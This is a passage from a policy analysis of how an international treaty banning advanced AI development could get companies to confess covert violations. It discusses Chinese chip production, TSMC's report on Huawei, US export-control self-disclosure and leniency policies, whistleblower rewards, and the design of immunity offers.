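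Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies for its Ascend AI processors in 2026, including some from its inventory, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Up to three-quarters of its 2026 production thus seems to depend on stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes.

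Manufacturing is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar technology at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC gets fewer working dies from each wafer, too. But it probably has enough factory space. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of them.

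These shortages seriously hinder a government trying to overtake American developers, but they would barely affect its ability to break a strict treaty. Huawei's 910C processor contains two dies and has roughly three-quarters of an H100's speed, so a secret cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would need fewer than 3,000 dies, or less than 0.2 per cent of the 2026 target.

### Ownership, party influence and private interests

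The Chinese state controls these companies to different degrees. It can appoint and dismiss the managers of companies it owns outright, such as the grid operators, so these companies could hardly confess against its wishes. SMIC is a less clear case because it also has private and foreign shareholders, but its state investors could probably prevent a confession.

The Communist Party also influences private companies. Chinese company law requires them to let party members form an organisation within the firm. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges all organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Outsiders can't easily tell how often officials use these powers against an unwilling company. But if managers expect officials to use them, that may be enough to make the company cooperate in a covert violation.

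The companies also have their own commercial interests. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 and must compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. The Decoder reports that Huawei is building factories that could equal or surpass SMIC's capacity, so it may become a rival to its supplier. If Huawei broke a treaty on its own initiative, Cambricon would gain from reporting it, and the government would probably welcome the report. A Chinese leniency programme could work quite well against such a violation, because SMIC, the memory maker and any outside cloud company would all be independent of Huawei.

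If the government were the principal, that rivalry would matter much less. The Soviet programme had rivalries too. Davis notes that it sometimes gave the same project to several institutes to see which did best, and the foreign and defence ministries disagreed about Sverdlovsk. None of this led to a confession, because the losing side had no outside authority to turn to. Chinese companies have foreign customers, offices and investors, and their engineers travel far more freely than Soviet weapons scientists could, so individual defections are more likely than they were in the Soviet Union. But a company whose factories and managers are in China still could not escape the government's control.

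### TSMC's report about Huawei

TSMC is a Taiwanese company, and the Chinese government can't give it orders. TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of American sanctions. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found a die made by TSMC, the Taipei Times (2024) reported.

TechInsights told TSMC about the finding before publishing it, and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department, according to an unnamed source in The Japan Times (2024). Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* gives a slightly different account, in which TSMC made its report after receiving a suspicious order for something that resembled Huawei's processor. Both may be true, but TSMC spotted the problem itself only if the order came before TechInsights' warning. Otherwise, it was reporting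 something that was about to become public anyway.

TSMC also stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TechSpot reports that unnamed sources told Reuters that Huawei had given its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC as an order from its own customer. Sophgo says it obeys the law and has no direct business links with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Sophgo to its Entity List.

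TSMC still faced a possible fine after making its report. In April 2025 Reuters reported that the company might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle an American investigation, as Cao (2025) summarises in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*. The law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine would imply at least $500 million worth of dies. It was unclear then how or when the case would end.

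This is the only case here in which a foreign supplier to China's AI industry is known to have gone to the authorities. It is somewhat encouraging, because TSMC could use its order records to connect a die in a Huawei product to a particular customer, which TechInsights could not have done with a microscope. But TSMC apparently supplied the dies unwittingly, so it was reporting its customer's deception rather than confessing to collusion. Its report also came late. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei had already stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies. With enough memory, these could make processors equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, slightly more than the whole Abilene site.

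TechInsights was not part of the supply chain. Like the researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars, it needed a product that anyone could buy, and a secret government project would not sell one.

### A classified American project

A secret project in the United States might leave no American AI developer, cloud company or chip designer free to confess, even though these companies are private and can sue their government.

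A company and its employees need security clearances before they can work on a classified contract, and the employees sign secrecy agreements that still bind them after they leave. The Espionage Act makes it a crime to pass national defence information to people who are not entitled to receive it. International inspectors would presumably be among those people unless Congress changed the law. If a contractor confessed to them, immunity under the treaty would protect it from the treaty's penalties but not from American prosecutors. The contractor could also lose its clearance, and with it all its other classified work.

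American law lets employees of intelligence contractors report an urgent concern to an inspector general, who can pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. This might expose a project that an agency was hiding from Congress, but it would do nothing about one that the committees had accepted. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, but the officials who decide what to classify may be the same ones who approved the violation.

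The PRISM surveillance programme, from which Grimes took his lower leak rate, is an example. Large internet companies supplied data under secret legal orders, and none of them exposed the programme. Edward Snowden, who worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, did so in 2013 after flying to Hong Kong, where he gave documents to journalists. Like Pasechnik, he was an individual who first got out of his government's reach.

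The United States still differs from the Soviet Union in ways that would help inspectors. A company can usually turn down a classified contract, journalists can publish what they learn, and a new president may want to reveal a predecessor's secrets. An American project would therefore be harder to keep secret for 14 years. But these differences mostly give individuals and politicians opportunities to expose a project. Once a contractor has joined, it is in much the same position as a Chinese company under the intelligence law, although its managers would have a better chance of defending themselves in court.

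### When separate firms count as one

Competition authorities already have to decide when companies with different names are really one. In 2016 the European Commission reviewed a nuclear joint venture between the French company EDF and China General Nuclear. It concluded that Chinese state-owned energy companies did not have the power to decide independently of the government body that supervised them, so it added their revenues together.

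An AI treaty would need a broader test, because a state can silence companies it doesn't own. Suppose the company in the earlier model, with its $1 million yearly gain and $10 million fine, knows that inspectors will discover everything this year. If it stays silent, it keeps one year's gain but pays the fine, so it loses $9 million. Immunity would save it that $9 million, so a government can keep it quiet by credibly threatening to take more than that, even though discovery is certain. For a chip factory that needs state permits and loans, the threat could be many times larger, and its managers might also go to prison.

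The government can make the same threat to every company in the chain, so adding companies does not make a confession much more likely. Raising the treaty's fines would give companies more reason to confess only if the government let them pay the fines themselves, because a company that the state would compensate has nothing to fear from inspectors.

A company is therefore independent of the principal if its property, customers and staff are mostly beyond the principal's reach. By this test, TSMC was independent of the Chinese government in 2024. If the allegations against Sophgo are true, it was not independent, even though it was a separate private company and lost its best supplier because of the affair.

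### Restoring a second party

Foreign suppliers are the most obvious independent parties that could expose a state's project. Export controls limit how many chips China can get, but they also encourage it to replace these suppliers, which might notice a violation. Nvidia's chief executive says that its market share in China has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware, so Nvidia now has few lawful customers there that it could report on. Much of the foreign memory that Huawei still uses comes from smugglers or from old stocks, whose sellers don't know how it is being used now.

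Supervised trade might give inspectors more witnesses. If treaty members sold China chips for permitted uses and serviced them on site, foreign engineers would regularly visit its data centres. But China would also have more chips to misuse, so the trade would be worthwhile only if the engineers could see nearly all of them. Makers of chip-manufacturing machines may be better witnesses. SMIC uses lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a supplier that maintains such machines can learn how heavily a factory uses them without adding to China's stock of chips.

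A treaty could also require each member to pass a law that lets contractors report violations to inspectors despite any secrecy agreement. Such a law would remove one of the main obstacles to a confession in a country with independent courts, but a government that controlled its courts could pass the law and ignore it.

A change of government can also restore a second party. Yeltsin admitted what Gorbachev's government had denied. But he did not fully control the people who had run the programme, and he complained that his own deputies could not find out what was happening. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that in September 1992 Russia agreed to give Britain and the United States unlimited access to its non-military biological sites and left the military ones to further talks. Those talks stalled over what Russia could inspect in return. In 1998 Alibek testified that foreign inspectors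 had never seen the main military laboratories.

### What inspectors would have to rely on

Scher treats a highly competent secret state project as one of the three main threats to a ban on AI research. To counter it, he relies mostly on intelligence agencies and on individuals. He also wants world leaders to declare publicly that taking part in banned research is a serious offence, even under orders. Such a declaration might have mattered at Biopreparat, where scientists had never read the treaty they were breaking. A government planning a violation could make the declaration insincerely, but its researchers would still hear it, and some might believe it.

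Inspectors also need to follow up on what a defector tells them. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The state has no right to refuse, but no member has ever made such a demand. The convention also lets inspectors interview staff. Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow have forbidden each side to interfere with the other's satellites and other means of remote monitoring, and an AI treaty could do the same.

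AI is easier to inspect than germ weapons in one respect. The Soviet Union could disguise a weapons plant as a drug factory because the two use similar equipment, and it could grow new stocks from a small sample. AI chips can't be grown, and Scher and colleagues would track them from the factories that make them, of which China has only a few. A state that controls its whole supply chain has therefore also made it easier for inspectors to know which sites to monitor. Inspectors would have to count working dies, since the number per wafer varies, and their count would have to be very accurate to miss fewer than 3,000 out of 1.6 million. They would also need records of the chips that existed before the treaty, including whatever remained of the TSMC stockpile.

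Inspectors would again depend on a defector like Pasechnik for anything made before the counting began. The first Western visitors reached Biopreparat more than a year after he defected, and its staff had used the time to prepare. Even 100 H100s could complete the smallest banned training run three times in a year.

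## What a company that confesses is offered now

If a company confesses to breaking American export rules, the Commerce Department may reduce its fine and the Justice Department may decide not to prosecute it. Neither department designed its offer for an AI treaty, but both offers already cover chip smuggling.

### Disclosure to the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security imposes civil penalties for export violations. A company can report its own violations to the bureau in a voluntary self-disclosure. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, the Justice, Commerce and Treasury departments explained in a 2023 joint note that a company earns credit if it reports promptly after learning of a possible violation and before the government discovers it.

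Commerce's penalty guidelines roughly halve the starting figure for the fine when a company discloses a violation. In the earlier example of a distributor that had finished its work, staying silent cost an expected $3.4 million. Disclosing would reduce the $10 million fine to about $5 million, so the distributor would still do better to stay silent.

A company has to report a violation before investigators find out about it, but it gains nothing extra by reporting before its partners. It doesn't have to supply evidence against them, though cooperation helps. Companies have long made hundreds of these disclosures a year, mostly about minor or technical mistakes. A manufacturer that reports a wrongly labelled shipment doesn't expose a partner, so the number of disclosures is weak evidence that conspirators would use the scheme.

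### The Justice Department's policy of March 2026

The Justice Department handles criminal cases. Until 2026, its National Security Division, which prosecutes export and sanctions crimes, had its own policy on self-reporting. A company that reported itself, cooperated fully and put things right would generally get a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors bring no charges as long as the company keeps certain promises.

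On 10 March 2026 the department announced a single policy for all corporate crime except antitrust. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it replaced the division's own policy. The division confirmed on 30 March that the new policy covers export controls and sanctions. According to Steptoe (2026), another law firm, a company that meets the conditions now normally receives a declination, which means that prosecutors don't bring a case.

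Davis Polk (2026) sets out those conditions. The company must report in good faith, reasonably soon after it learns of the misconduct, and before the department knows of it or there is an imminent threat of disclosure or investigation. It must then hand over all relevant facts and all evidence that legal privilege doesn't protect, which would include evidence against its partners. In return, it pays no penalty and avoids a monitor, an outsider whom prosecutors appoint to watch a company's behaviour.

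A company can lose the right to a declination if the offence was especially serious, harmful or widespread within the firm, though prosecutors may still grant one. This is a large gap for an AI treaty, because helping to train a banned model would presumably be a serious offence. The participants in the alleged Super Micro scheme faced much the same problem under the older policy, which also made an exception for aggravating factors.

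Being first matters only because a company must report the misconduct before the department knows about it. A company that reports in good faith after its partner has confessed may qualify as a "near miss" under the policy. If so, it gets a non-prosecution agreement and a fine 50 to 75 per cent below the bottom of the normal range.

This reduction in the fine for companies that don't confess first is large enough to weaken the race to confess. In the earlier table, silence was worth −$0.3 million to each of four conspirators, because each risked paying the full $10 million fine if another confessed first. Suppose instead that a company whose partner confesses first pays only a quarter to a half of the fine, but pays all of it if inspectors discover the violation on their own. Silence is then worth between $1.1 million and $1.8 million, so each company keeps quiet. Even with five conspirators,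 silence would be worth at least $0.6 million.

| | Antitrust leniency | Justice Department, export crimes | Commerce Department, civil penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome for the company | No criminal charges | No prosecution, fine or monitor | About half the fine |
| Does being first matter? | Yes, only one company at a time can hold the first place | Only because the department must not already know | Only being ahead of the government |
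| Evidence against others | Required | Required as part of full cooperation | Helpful |
| Cooperating staff | Safe from charges if the company confesses early enough | No automatic protection | No protection from criminal charges |

A company that reports an export violation only to Commerce would not qualify for the Justice Department's offer, which requires disclosure to the right part of the department. Akin Gump's *DOJ National Security Division Clarifies Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process* (2026) advises companies to send reports of possible crimes to the National Security Division.

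A report also doesn't count as voluntary if the company already had a duty to disclose the conduct to the Justice Department. Earlier sections suggested requiring hosting companies and chip sellers to report suspicious customers. If a treaty copied the Justice Department's condition, that requirement would disqualify them from immunity, so a treaty would need to offer immunity even for overdue mandatory reports.

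The policy is more lenient than antitrust law toward a company whose employee reports first. The company can still earn a declination if it reports itself within 120 days of receiving the employee's complaint and meets the other conditions. That could encourage companies to take internal complaints seriously. But 120 days is ten times as long as the smallest banned training run would take on 1,000 chips, so a treaty would need a much shorter deadline.

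### MilliporeSigma's confession

The best-documented export case of this kind involves MilliporeSigma, an American subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA. MilliporeSigma sold biochemicals to universities at a discount. According to the Department of Justice's May 2024 press release *Ringleader and Company Insider Plead Guilty to Defrauding Biochemical Company*, an outside buyer, Pen Yu, got these discounts from July 2016 to May 2023 by posing as a member of a Florida university laboratory. A MilliporeSigma salesman, Gregory Muñoz, helped him in exchange for thousands of dollars in gift cards. A university stockroom worker passed the goods to Yu, who repacked them and sent them to China with false export documents.

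For almost seven years, nobody in the scheme confessed. MilliporeSigma's compliance staff then noticed suspicious orders, and the company hired outside lawyers. A week later, the lawyers reported the matter to the National Security Division, before they understood the full extent of the scheme. The company also identified evidence that gave investigators legal grounds to search homes and electronic devices.

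In May 2024 MilliporeSigma became the first company that the department declined to prosecute under the division's policy. The department's letter to the company's lawyers gives reasons that few AI suppliers could cite. Most of the chemicals didn't need an export licence, and in the quantities sold they posed no significant threat to national security. The company was also a victim, since the false university connection had cost it more than $4.9 million in discounts and other benefits. Prosecutors found that it had made no unlawful gains, so it had nothing to repay.

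The individuals did worse than the company. Yu, Muñoz and a third conspirator, Jonathan Thyng, all pleaded guilty. Yu got more than three and a half years in prison, later reduced to two and a half, according to the Department of Justice's *Company Insider Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2025). Muñoz got 18 months and Thyng got probation. The company's letter explicitly did not protect any individual from prosecution.

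MilliporeSigma was therefore in the position Super Micro claims to be in, that of an honest company with a dishonest employee. It could report the scheme without incriminating the people who ran the company. If its directors had approved the sales, they would have risked prison by reporting them. The 2026 policy no longer treats the involvement of senior executives as an aggravating circumstance, so a company whose directors took part could still get a declination, but this would not protect the directors from prosecution.

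Few companies have used the offer in this way. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that the division's second declination came in 2025, for a NASA contractor that also reported violations by one of its employees. The law firm Covington (2024) contrasts MilliporeSigma with the software company SAP, which in 2021 got a non-prosecution agreement with burdensome obligations. Neither declination shows that a company would report partners it had knowingly conspired with. It is too early to tell whether the more generous 2026 policy will lead such companies to report.

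### Rewards for informants on chip smuggling

A bill in Congress, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay individuals who report export violations to the Commerce Department. The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026, and the Congressional Record (2026) prints the text. A House committee had approved a companion bill in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), an unofficial tracker. In June the Senate's bill was pending in the House, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), written by a firm that represents informants. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

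An informant whose original information led to a fine would receive 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collected. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers went to China. The maximum fine for those servers would have been $1.02 billion, so an informant whose tip led to it would have received between $102 million and $306 million if the government had collected it all. But much of the money might lie with foreign buyers who would never pay, which would reduce the reward.

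In its *Issue Brief*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expects the programme to pay for itself. It cites the Securities and Exchange Commission's similar programme, which has helped to produce more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. That is encouraging, though companies that trade on American stock markets are easier to fine than smugglers abroad.

The bill would let foreigners claim rewards, which matters because most of the brokers and hosts in the chip cases work outside the United States. It would exclude people on American sanctions lists, including the Entity List. Informants could report anonymously through a lawyer, but Commerce could require them to identify themselves before it paid. Commerce could also share an informant's identity with foreign police who promised to keep it confidential, which might worry an informant whose own government was involved.

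The bill has no general ban on paying people who took part in a violation, but it bars rewards for information obtained by criminal means. A smuggler would need a lawyer to find out whether that covers what he learned by smuggling. The bill also grants no immunity, so the government could pay him for a tip and still prosecute him for his part in the scheme. Companies get no immunity either, and they can't collect rewards because the bill defines a whistleblower as an individual.

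Compliance staff and auditors could normally claim a reward only if they had told their own company and waited 120 days, or if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation or that reporting was necessary to prevent serious financial harm. Super Micro's compliance team was best placed to notice the alleged diversion, so this rule restricts some of the most useful witnesses. The rule presumably exists because companies would stop trusting their own investigators if those investigators could collect rewards for reporting what they found.

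### What the draft treaty promises to suppliers

MIRI's ideas for a treaty also appear on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of the institute's leading figures. Article X of that version would protect individuals who, in good faith, give credible information about a violation to a member state or to the international agency running the treaty. It would specifically cover reports of concealed chips, undeclared data centres, banned training or research, and false declarations. Employees, contractors, officials and suppliers would qualify for protection, as would family members and close associates who are at risk.

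Member states would have to prevent retaliation, including dismissal, violence, imprisonment and "civil or criminal actions". Secrecy agreements that limited such reports would be void. States would also have to offer informants and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. The article says it provides "incentives" but doesn't name any reward.

The article probably doesn't cover a guilty company. It refers to everyone on its list as individuals, and its offer to bring family to safety can apply only to human beings. A lawyer might argue that a company counts as a person, since the list includes suppliers and "other persons", but the safer reading is that the article protects the owner of a small chip distributor and leaves the distributor itself exposed to prosecution.

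Even the owner's position is unclear if he took part in the violation. The article forbids criminal action in retaliation, so a state couldn't prosecute him for making the report. It might still prosecute him for selling the chips, since it would have had the same reason to do so without the report. If the drafters want accomplices to confess, they need to add immunity for the violation.

That immunity would also have to be enforceable in national courts. The international agency could not ensure this alone, because national prosecutors don't answer to it. MilliporeSigma's letter came from two offices of the Justice Department and would not have bound a prosecutor in Singapore. Each member state would have to pass a law requiring its courts to dismiss any case covered by an immunity granted under the treaty. The United States would probably need an act of Congress for this.

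Such a law would help little if the state itself were the violator. The article would make mistreating an informant a further breach of the treaty, but that might not deter a government already training banned models. Asylum is more useful, and would have suited Pasechnik, who only had to get himself out of the Soviet Union. A company could evacuate its managers and their families if they left before the government learned of the report, but it would have to leave its factory and customers behind.

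A confidential report might be safer than an open confession. The article limits who may learn an informant's name, and the agency could follow up with a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site to which the state must grant access within 24 hours. However, if only three companies knew about the site, the government would have a good idea of who had reported it. The government might also be able to block the visit, because a majority of the treaty's executive council has to approve each inspection. Scher and colleagues propose a council that would start with only the United States and China, so both would have to agree.

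### Terms for a corporate offer

An offer would have to combine parts of these schemes before a guilty supplier could accept it. The most important part comes from antitrust, where the first company to confess is guaranteed first place in line for immunity. The treaty could let a company claim that place with a single application, and every member state would recognise the date and time it was filed. The immunity should also cover related offences such as forgery and false export declarations. Otherwise, a prosecutor could still charge the company for falsifying the paperwork that went with the violation.

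Staff need protection too, because they decide whether the company confesses. An AI treaty should protect those who cooperate, as antitrust does. Immunity for those who refuse is unnecessary and would remove their reason to help.

Payment for lost business is harder to design. Suppose the host in the earlier example lost customers who brought in $147 million a year, and kept 30 per cent of revenue as profit. Covering three years of lost profit would cost about $132 million, much less than the $441 million in lost revenue. The members would need to set aside money for this in advance, because they couldn't count on collecting fines. They should pay only for lawful business that the company lost by confessing. Otherwise, a supplier might join a violation just to report it and collect the payment.

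Requiring a company to repay its past profits can also deter it from confessing. In the distributor example, repaying the $1 million made on one sale still costs less than the $3.4 million expected cost of silence. After four such sales, the distributor would have to repay $4 million, and silence would be the better choice. Requiring full repayment would therefore discourage the longest-serving accomplices, who may know the most. Capping the repayment would look less fair but would probably produce more confessions.

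These offers work only if the company expects to lose more by staying silent. In the model of a lone supplier, the fine has to exceed the yearly gain divided by the yearly chance of discovery. If that chance is about 3 per cent, as the smuggling figures suggested, the fine must be more than 33 times the yearly gain. For the host above, with $44 million a year in profit at stake, that is about $1.5 billion, five times Megaspeed's revenue in 2024. A company can't pay more than it owns, so members would also need other penalties, such as cutting it off from new chips or prosecuting its managers. If better inspections raised the chance of discovery to 10 per cent, the fine would only have to exceed ten times the yearly gain.

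### False reports and planted confessions

Rewards attract people with nothing useful to report, as well as competitors who would like inspectors to search a rival. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay only for information given under penalty of perjury, and would let the Commerce Department ban people who repeatedly sent in reports that weren't credible. A treaty could copy both rules. A company that confesses is normally easier to believe than an informant who accuses somebody else, because it admits its own guilt. Immunity weakens that advantage, since the company then risks less by confessing.

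It is also unattractive to pay a company that helped to break the treaty while its honest competitors get nothing. The usual defence is that without the company's evidence, everyone involved might escape punishment. That justifies immunity more easily than a profit, which is another reason to limit payments to compensation for lost lawful business. The decision not to prosecute MilliporeSigma was less open to this objection because the company had been cheated.

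A violator could exploit the offer by having a supplier it controls send inspectors to the wrong place. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, unless the council changes the limit. If inspectors had 100 equally plausible tips and only one was true, they would have a 20 per cent chance of visiting the right site that year. They could improve the odds by checking each tip against chip registers, power records and satellite pictures before asking for a visit.

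A controlled supplier might also confess to something true but minor. If it confessed first, it would get the only full immunity, and an independent supplier with better evidence would have less reason to come forward. The treaty could guard against this by refusing first place to any company the principal controlled, though inspectors would then have to establish who owned or controlled each applicant. A second safeguard could follow the Justice Department's letter to MilliporeSigma, which lets prosecutors reopen the case if new information changes their assessment. Under a similar treaty rule, a company that had left out the main violation would lose its immunity, and first place would pass to the next company to confess.
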